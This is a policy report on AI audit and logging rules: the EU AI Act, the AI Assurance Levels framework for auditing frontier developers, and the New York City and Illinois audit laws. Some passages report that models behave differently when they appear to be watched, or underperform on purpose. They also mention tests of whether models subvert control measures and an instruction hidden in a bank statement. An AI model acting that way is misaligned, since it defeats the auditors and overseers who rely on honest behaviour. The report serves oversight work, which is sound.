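Article 12 has no such list for the loan system. It does not mention the model version, the prompt, the edition of the lending policy that the system retrieved or the officer who confirmed the refusal. The software company might therefore log only the time, the application number and the score. An authority could reasonably object that nobody can spot a substantial modification without version numbers, but the company would have to infer that from the article's stated purposes for logging. The wording is general because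 the article also has to suit systems that mark exams or help run a power grid. Article 12 also does not require hash chains or outside copies, so an outsider may still find it hard to trust a log that complies.

Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The Future of Life Institute's text of Article 19 gives this minimum for providers, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* gives the matching rule for deployers. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires, which may mean keeping them longer.

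Suppose the bank refuses the baker a loan in March, and in November she learns that salaried applicants with similar accounts got loans. The software company, which is not a financial institution, may have deleted its logs in September, so the bank's records would be crucial. But if the system runs on the software company's servers, the bank may never have controlled the detailed logs. Its contract should therefore require the company to give it a copy or keep the logs for longer.

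### ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1

Two technical standards are meant to supply the missing detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, provides the technical foundation for logging, while the European one, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and links its requirements to the Act. Using either is voluntary, but once the EU has published a reference to a European standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements.

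| | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Logging for AI systems in general | Logging for the purposes of Article 12 |
| What to log | Errors and how the system handled them, with times, components and, where privacy permits, users | Events that bear on hazards, substantial modifications, monitoring after sale and the deployer's monitoring |
| How it leaves room for choice | No fixed format, only a sample data structure | The provider sets the level of traceability according to the possible harms |
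| Status | Final draft stage in June 2026 | Draft sent out for comment on 28 May 2026; publication planned for 30 May 2027 |

The description of the international standard's contents comes from VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), which is based on an earlier draft. In that draft, routine operation, automated monitoring and human oversight can each trigger a log entry. An officer who overrode the loan system's recommendation would presumably trigger an entry for human oversight, giving an auditor a record of human decisions that Article 12 does not explicitly require.

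*AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that does not happen, such as a review that an officer never carried out. It also requires the provider to consider whether a possible harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace it to its source. That could mean keeping the baker's file for more than six months, although it is debatable whether a refused loan is irreversible. She could apply again, but she might have closed her bakery by then.

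In the European draft, traceability under Article 12 means being able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version put on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Such logs could show an unannounced change of model, but not an unfair refusal.

Neither standard was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. By October 2026, one harmonised standard, on quality management, had been published and the others were still in development, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). CEN warns that its logging draft may change.

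### Who carries out the conformity assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements. For seven of the eight points in Annex III, the provider carries out this assessment itself. The rules are in the European Commission's *Article 43* and, for regulated products, in the 2026 amendment. Notified bodies, which are organisations designated by member states, carry out any external assessments.

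| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Points 2 to 8 of Annex III, including education, employment, credit and public benefits | The provider, by internal control |
| Biometrics (point 1), if the provider has applied harmonised standards or the EU's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, if the standards and specifications are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body |
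| Regulated products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law specifies, which may be a notified body |

The loan system falls in the first row. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* gives the steps that the software company must take:

1. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the loan system meets the requirements on matters such as risk management, logs and oversight.
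3. It verifies that the way it developed the system, and its monitoring after sale, are consistent with the documentation.

According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the company then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the system. A bank that sees the marking can tell that the company vouches for its product, but not whether anyone else has tested it. The procedure may not even count as an internal audit in the ISO sense, because Annex VI does not require the people doing the checks to be independent of the team that built the system.

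Unfinished standards can change who assesses a biometric system. If neither harmonised standards nor common specifications exist when the rules start to apply, the provider must have the system assessed by a notified body. Loan systems are unaffected, because their providers do the assessment themselves in either case.

Even regulated products do not always need an outside assessor. AI used as a safety component makes a product high-risk only if the product's own law requires third-party assessment. But some of those laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. The amendment confirms that the manufacturer keeps this option if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the AI.

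A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Replacing the language model in the loan system could qualify, since the new model might treat applicants differently. The software company would initially judge whether the change was substantial and, if so, assess the modified system itself.

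The European Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses without a new act of Parliament. It must consider how well internal control protects people and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

### The case for and against the delay

The amendment postponed the duties for listed uses by 16 months from 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products by 12 months from 2 August 2027. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), members approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the postponement was meant to prevent legal uncertainty.

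The main reason for the delay was the lack of standards. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, later extended to August 2025. The standards bodies missed both deadlines. Many national authorities were also set up late, and according to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, keeping the original date would have risked a significant and unjustified rise in costs.

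The loan system example supports this argument. Under the original timetable, the software company would have had to decide for itself in August 2026 what an adequate log contained. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches of a company's duties. Even on the new timetable, the company will have only about six months to adapt its system if the European logging standard appears on schedule at the end of May 2027.

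Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the EU has only given itself more time. She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She is largely right about the changes in the software company's case, because the amendment leaves Articles 12 and 14 as they were and the company will face nearly the same duties 16 months later. Smaller companies get some relief, including a simplified form for technical documentation. Whether the duties are excessive is a separate question. Applicants such as the baker will wait longer for protection because of the delay.

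If the software company puts the loan system on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only once the system's design changes significantly. Until then, the company can keep selling the same type and model to new customers. This exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and to describe later changes as minor, but language model systems change often, so many will probably lose it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

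### Checks by public authorities

Under internal control, the software company judges a product it wants to sell. This kind of conflict of interest led Mökander and colleagues to call for external audits. But market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can check the company's work later. Under Article 21, they can demand the documentation and any logs the company controls if they give reasons. Supplying misleading information can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

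The responsible authority depends on who made the system. A national authority would supervise the software company, because it built on another developer's model. If the bank were the provider, its financial supervisor would normally take that role. If the model's developer had made the loan system itself, the Commission's AI Office would supervise it. The office can inspect premises, appoint independent auditors and order a company to preserve data.

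A company that may have to hand over its records to an authority has a reason to keep them in order. But authorities normally step in after a system is on the market, when it may already have affected thousands of applicants, and they need staff who can interpret the records. The EU cited the late establishment of national authorities as a reason for the delay, which weakens the case for relying on them instead of outside assessment.

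Under the Act, the baker can complain to a market surveillance authority, which could prompt a check. She can also ask the bank to explain the system's role in its decision. A national equality body could also obtain the system's documentation through that authority. If the documents do not settle whether the system discriminated, Article 77 allows the body to request technical tests. A paired test of self-employed and salaried applicants would be an obvious choice if national equality law covered employment status.

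## Assurance levels for audits of AI developers

The company that sold the bank its loan system can read the developer's documentation for the language model inside it and test the model from outside, but it cannot see whether the developer ran its safety tests as described or who judged the results good enough. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine the developer. Their framework includes much of what the governance and model audits of the three-layered approach cover, and adds four grades of confidence, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

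### What a frontier AI audit covers

In a frontier AI audit, a third party verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep, secure access to non-public information. "Frontier AI" means general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. The framework focuses on developers that keep their models' weights private. It leaves out companies, such as the bank, that only deploy other developers' models.

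The auditor looks at four categories of risk:

- **Intentional misuse:** people use the system to do harm, for example through cyberattacks or fraud.
- **Unintended behaviour:** the system does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as permanently deleting critical files.
- **Information security:** someone steals or tampers with the model, or takes users' data.
- **Emergent social phenomena:** harm grows out of people's dealings with AI, as when a user becomes emotionally dependent on it.

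To check the list, the researchers went through the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered every incident except those that did little harm or did not involve frontier AI, such as self-driving car incidents. The researchers deliberately leave out slow changes in society, such as the loss of skills that people hand over to AI. Biased lending could count as unintended behaviour, but the researchers are mainly concerned with large-scale harm, so a bank should not assume that the auditor looked for biased lending.

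### Why the auditor examines the whole company

An auditor can also make an abstraction error about a whole company, by being right about one model but wrong about the company's risks. The developer may run internal versions with fewer safeguards, or custom versions for particular customers, that the auditor never saw. It may also protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, so a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards.

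Brundage and colleagues therefore want the auditor to study models and systems, computing hardware, and governance together. Hardware matters because a large training run that nobody announced could account for much of the company's risk. Knowing how the company is governed helps the auditor judge the other evidence. For example, a safety report deserves less trust if its author was under pressure to finish before a launch date.

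### The four levels

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a supportable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, including its written reasoning; an organisation chart and some staff interviews | Most of what the company states | The tests found no sign of a particular dangerous ability |
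| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; internal safety documents, decision records and past incidents; staff from several departments | That the areas sampled are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release procedure for this system |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
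| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure and inspections at short notice | That no evasion technique exists that expert designers have never thought of | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own private tests, try some attacks, read the documents they receive and interview a few key people. They can spot glaring gaps, such as a safety filter that fails under standard tests, but are likely to miss an ability that takes skill to draw out of the model, or a procedure that exists only on paper. The paper acknowledges that some other fields would not call such an engagement an audit. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, adds that tests of the final version come too late for some of the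 worst risks, which can arise while a company uses an unreleased model internally.

AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests and compare the model they examined with the one customers use. This can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but probably not a hidden system or a sophisticated fraud.

At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope, and auditors review major decisions as they happen. AAL-4 is meant for people who believe the company would take any chance to cheat, and so would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high. It borrows from arms control verification and includes several independently chosen audit teams, rewards for whistleblowers, and destructive testing of hardware samples to look for tampering.

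An assurance level describes how sure the auditor is of their conclusions about a company. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at AAL-1. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but thought that with large investments AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

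### How a bank could read an AAL-1 report

Suppose the bank obtains an AAL-1 report on the model in its loan system. Over three weeks, the auditor sent the model 400 requests for help with new kinds of cyberattack, and none of the replies worked. The auditor also read the developer's safety policy and found nothing in the documentation that contradicted it.

The bank can infer that the model seldom helps with requests like these. None of the 400 requests got a useful reply, so by the rule of three the 95% upper bound on the rate of useful replies is 3 / 400, or 0.75%. This bound applies only to the kind of request the auditor tried, and a more skilful attacker might do better. The bank cannot conclude that the developer follows its safety policy, because the auditor only compared documents with other documents and did not check the developer's practice.

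Nothing in the report concerns loans, so the bank still has to do the following:

1. Confirm that its system uses the version the auditor tested, with the same filters.
2. Run paired tests with its own prompts and lending policy, for example on self-employed and salaried applicants.
3. Attack its own product. The auditor typed requests to the model directly, but the loan system also reads documents from applicants, and someone could hide an instruction to the model in a bank statement.
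4. Place known errors in the loan officers' queue and count how many they catch.

An AAL-2 report would give the bank more information about the developer but would not shorten this list much. Brundage and colleagues agree that high-risk uses need their own assessments. They argue that an audit of a company like the bank is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. This is reasonable, because the bank could not find a fault in the developer's training process by testing loan applications.

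### Audits and pilots since the proposal

In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. The paper counts this review among the first AAL-1 audits. Fortune (2026) likewise compared the lowest level to the outside evaluations that AI companies already used.

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Brundage and colleagues had suggested embedded auditors as a low-technology route to continuous monitoring, noting that American regulators use them at large financial institutions and nuclear plants. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team this kind of access.

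METR published two assessments on 5 November. The first, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In the second, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that an early warning threshold had been crossed by then.

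That partial disagreement suggests that METR did more than endorse the company's view. METR's work does not match any one level exactly. Its access went well beyond AAL-1, but METR concentrated on one kind of risk and published three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement, whereas an AAL-2 audit takes months and covers more of the company.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as partners. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the means of controlling them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

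NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo secured the right to explain its working conditions publicly, so readers can at least take the limits into account.

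### Auditors who depend on the company

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one who is too critical. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI assessments have a similar weakness. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid a supposedly external assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results.

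The paper first proposes rules to limit conflicts of interest. Payment must not depend on the findings, lead auditors may not hold shares in the company, and people who move between auditing and industry should observe a cooling-off period. Audit firms should also avoid earning a large share of their income from one client. Other fields cap that share at 10% or 15%, but there are few frontier AI developers, and a firm whose income came equally from five of them would earn 20% from each. The paper therefore suggests that AI may need a higher limit, which would weaken the safeguard.

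The paper's second reply is to have someone other than the audited company pay, which AAL-3 requires. The money could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy, or businesses that use the models. Insurers are an attractive choice because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. But the evidence on these arrangements is thin, so the paper recommends research instead of a particular arrangement, and calls for progress by the end of 2026.

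Rules to keep evaluators independent are mostly still proposals. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and do no other significant business with the companies they evaluate. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a separate body to handle accreditation and funding. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Whether Accenture meets the letter's conditions depends partly on how much other business it does with Anthropic.

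Even if someone else paid for the audit, an auditor might go easy on a company for fear of losing access to its next model, or out of friendship. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the legal scholar Lilian Edwards, who calls embedding auditors among employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, also worries about friendships with staff. Yet he thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. The need for access to staff conflicts with the need to keep a distance from them, and rotating auditors might reduce the problem.

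Redactions are another source of dependence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but Edwards expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial. Brundage and colleagues propose sending disputes to arbitration and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. METR had a more modest protection, which let it disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers still cannot check whether the missing material supports the conclusion.

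Several of the framework's authors also have a stake, because they work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, all of which now carry out this kind of assessment. To their credit, they also propose an oversight body that could inspect auditors' work and revoke their accreditation.

### Findings that go stale

Audit findings can be old by the time they are published. METR's review of the July models came out almost four months after the date it applied to.

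Brundage and colleagues' rule that findings lapse with their assumptions would cover material changes to the model version, the safety settings or the way customers reach the model. They also want auditors to check different things at different speeds:

| What the auditor examines | When |
|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture and security practices | Once or twice a year |
| Training runs, releases and serious incidents | Whenever one occurs |
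| The behaviour and settings of the service in use | Continuously, with automated tools |

In the bank example, a new safety filter would invalidate the result of the 400 requests, because the auditor tested the old filter. A finding about who may approve a release could remain valid. The bank's contract should require the developer to tell the bank about such changes.

It is difficult to decide what counts as a material change, and the paper acknowledges that there is no consensus. If every small update cancelled a finding, no finding would last, but a loose rule would leave outdated findings in force. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls for continuous assessment and detailed reports at least once a quarter. This would shorten the delay in updating findings, although a developer can release several models in three months.

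### Companies and models that behave differently when watched

A dishonest developer could show the auditor a well-behaved model and sell a different one, or train a model in secret. AAL-2 auditors can partly address the substitution by comparing statistical signatures of the two models. Secret training is harder to detect because the auditor has to establish that the developer has left nothing out.

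One technique for this is compute accounting, in which auditors compare the computing power a company has with the work it reports. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and an auditor checks a 30-day month:

1. The chips can supply 100,000 × 24 × 30 = 72 million chip-hours.
2. The company's records account for 69 million, including idle time.
3. The remaining 3 million chip-hours are unexplained.

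If 3 million chip-hours are unaccounted for in a month, and the company has to declare every training run above 5 million, it cannot have completed a secret run above that threshold within the month. But a run spread over two such months could use 6 million, so the auditor has to add up the unaccounted chip-hours over time. The auditor also cannot rule out a secret run if the company has chips the auditor does not know about, or labels the run as ordinary customer traffic.

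Some violations leave almost no trace in such accounts. For example, an employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Brundage and colleagues therefore combine technical checks with rewards for whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. These measures are sensible, but the stronger ones belong to AAL-3 and AAL-4, so anyone who reads an audit at a lower level has to assume that the company was broadly honest.

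The model may also behave differently under observation, even if the company is honest. Krywko describes a study from August 2026 in which Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously and reasoned for longer when the person appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to spot.

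Chiodo's remedy is to sample the model's work when it does not expect a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use do not help auditors anticipate new problems. He says the field does not really know how to solve this. Under the framework, AAL-2 auditors should use their access to the model's internals to look for deliberate underperformance. The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game gives that advice only qualified support, because of the false alarms.

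### A shortage of qualified auditors

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI, and that Apollo Research had 15 to 20 staff. Unless Apollo has grown since, the six people it is sending to OpenAI are at least 30% of its workforce. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work.

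A shortage of specialists may limit audits more than money does. Anthropic and Accenture's planned investments total at least $400 million a year, which would pay for 400 AAL-2 audits at $1 million each, far more than the existing specialists could carry out.

The paper proposes that a lead auditor take responsibility for each audit and hire specialists from other organisations in fields such as biology or computer security. It also proposes training academic researchers, who already have many of the necessary skills, and creating graded accreditation for auditors. It recommends limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, because a small firm might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit.

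Auditors take time to train and accredit. The paper warns that if companies or governments ask for more audits than competent people can perform, auditors will be tempted to cut corners. According to the paper, broad coverage is achievable at the lower assurance levels, but auditors could not immediately serve every frontier developer at the highest levels.

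## American laws that require or license outside auditors

New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to obtain outside audits of some hiring software since July 2023, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily gave outside evaluators access. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, describes it as the world's first to require published bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Illinois and California passed laws on AI auditing in 2026, but only New York City's has been in force long enough to have a track record.

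### Whom Local Law 144 covers

New York City law lets employers and employment agencies use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the details. They must post a summary of the results on their website and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that they use the tool. The auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped develop or use the tool. The department enforces the law but does not approve auditors.

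The law applies to jobs at an office in the city, and to remote jobs associated with such an office. It covers early screening as well as the final decision. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the department's guidance, the law does not cover software that only searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply.

Coverage also depends on how much the employer relies on the tool. The law covers a tool only if the employer uses nothing else, gives its output more weight than any other single criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, an employer that scores applicants with a language model needs an audit if it gives the score 40% of the weight, an interview 30% and experience 30%. If it instead gives the score and the interview 35% each, it needs no audit, because the score does not outweigh the interview.

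A language model that only summarises résumés may also fall outside the law, because the rule covers outputs such as scores, tags, recommendations and rankings. Yet a candidate could miss out on an interview because a summary left out a promotion.

### The impact ratio

The audit centres on one figure, which the auditor calculates for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two:

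impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. The selection rates are 30% and 50%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and calls for a closer look. The tool would have had to select 40 women to reach 0.8.

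Local Law 144 does not adopt that threshold or any other. Under this law, the employer in the example could publish the 0.6 and keep using the tool. Federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply, according to the department's guidance.

Ratios for small groups are unstable. In the rule's own example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.789 against White men, the most selected group. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they justify this and still report the group's size and selection rate. This avoids misleading figures, but the smallest groups may never get a ratio.

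For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can hide a large disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and nine of them are men, the selection rates are 9% and 1%, and the ratio for interviews is 0.11. The rule sets only a minimum, so an auditor could report both ratios.

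The ratio also does not account for qualifications, so a low ratio may reflect differences between the applicants, and a ratio of 1.0 may hide bias against a group that was better qualified. A paired test avoids this problem by keeping the qualifications the same. However, the rule requires auditors to use data from real applicants unless there are too few for a statistically significant audit, so a paired test could normally supplement the required calculation but not replace it.

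Real data have the advantage of showing what happened to people who applied, but they may be pooled from many employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on an audit of pooled data if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before, even if the other companies were hiring for different jobs. A pooled ratio of 0.95 could therefore include one employer with a ratio of 0.6.

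*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave much else to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Access is a particular problem because most employers rent their tools from vendors. *Null Compliance* reports that employers and their auditors typically have no direct access to the vendor's training data or the tool's inner workings.

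### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched for the documents that the law requires. They checked 391 employers between 24 October and 9 November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
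| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The figures may be slightly low, because the students did not apply for jobs and so could not see notices that employers mail or email to applicants. The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

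Metaxa and colleagues (2025) later found more audits, though over a longer period. They collected all 116 audits they knew to have been public between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city has no central collection, and they describe extensive difficulties in finding the documents and extracting data from them.

Applicants who do find a report may not learn much from it. The 18 reports in the Cornell study were only 13 different documents, because some employers posted the same report as their vendor. None explained the figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The reports omitted 20% of the impact ratios because the groups were too small, and most of those ratios were for Indigenous groups.

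### Why a missing report is hard to interpret

An employer without a report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have paid for an audit and kept it private, or posted the report where nobody could find it. The researchers therefore explicitly reject the conclusion that about 95% of the employers broke the law. They use the term "null compliance" for a situation in which an outsider can confirm that some employers comply but cannot show that any particular one does not.

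The compliance rate depends on the number of employers that the law covers, which nobody outside knows. Take the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, of which 14 had posted a report:

| If the law covered | Employers covered | Share with a report |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of them | 160 | 9% |
| 20% of them | 53 | 26% |
| Only those with a report | 14 | 100% |

Even these percentages are accurate only if every employer with a report needed one. One company in the study posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool did not meet the legal definition.

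When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. They may all have been right, but each had decided this for itself, and the law provides no formal way to challenge such a decision. One company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York to comply. The law therefore changed that company's hiring, but it is unclear whether applicants were better off being assessed by people instead.

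The published results are just as hard to interpret. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, which may be because most tools treat groups fairly evenly or because employers withheld worse results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8 for some group, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two areas.

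Selective publication could make audit results look much better than they are. Suppose 40 employers commission audits, and half of the audits contain a ratio below 0.8. If 16 of the 20 employers without a low ratio publish their audits, but only 2 of the 20 with one do, then 2 of the 18 published audits (11%) contain a low ratio, compared with 50% of all the audits.

Employers have a reason not to publish a low ratio, because it can attract a discrimination claim. The penalty for not publishing is between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day. At the higher figure, one violation that lasted a year would cost $547,500, and a discrimination case could cost much more. The law sets no minimum ratio but requires employers to publish evidence that could be used against them, so those with the worst results have the strongest reason not to comply.

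### The Comptroller's review of enforcement

A regulator could remedy this by investigating employers that have posted nothing. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the department's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

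The department relied mainly on complaints. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. Even if a call goes through, the department asks complainants in its guidance for the name and type of the tool, which a person who never received a notice is unlikely to know.

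The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. Nobody has fully investigated these potential violations, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the department's reviewers missed most of the problems.

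The 32 companies came from Cornell researchers' and the American Civil Liberties Union's lists of employers with published audits. The comparison therefore covers only companies that had at least tried to comply.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, since a complaints system that loses three calls in four would produce little evidence either way. According to Timko and Schmidt, who work for a consultancy that advises employers on such audits, the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to monitor whether audits are up to date, consult technical experts and ask employers for demonstrations of their tools. It declined to look for violations beyond those in complaints, to study why complaints are so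 rare, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

The sources disagree about whether the department could have done more. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives the department no power to open investigations on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, however, the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement. If the Comptroller is right, the department could start by asking large employers whether they use such tools and, if so, why they consider them exempt. The answers would help explain why some employers have disclosed nothing.

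New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees.

### Illinois: annual audits of the largest developers

Illinois regulates the companies that build the most capable models, while New York regulates employers that use finished tools. The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315) on 6 July 2026, making it the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill had passed the state's Senate by 52 votes to 5 and its House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). California and New York State had already passed similar laws without the audit requirement.

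The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires "large frontier developers" to hire an independent auditor every year. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first meets this definition if that is later.

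This definition leaves less room for interpretation than New York's, because a developer cannot avoid it by describing its internal procedures differently. From January 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency. The bill requires the agency to publish a list of developers that have filed and sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file. Anyone could notice if a well-known company with billions in revenue were missing from the list, whereas a missing audit report in New York City gives no such signal.

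### What the Illinois auditor checks

The Act requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds for dangerous abilities, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with these requirements, describes any material departures, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

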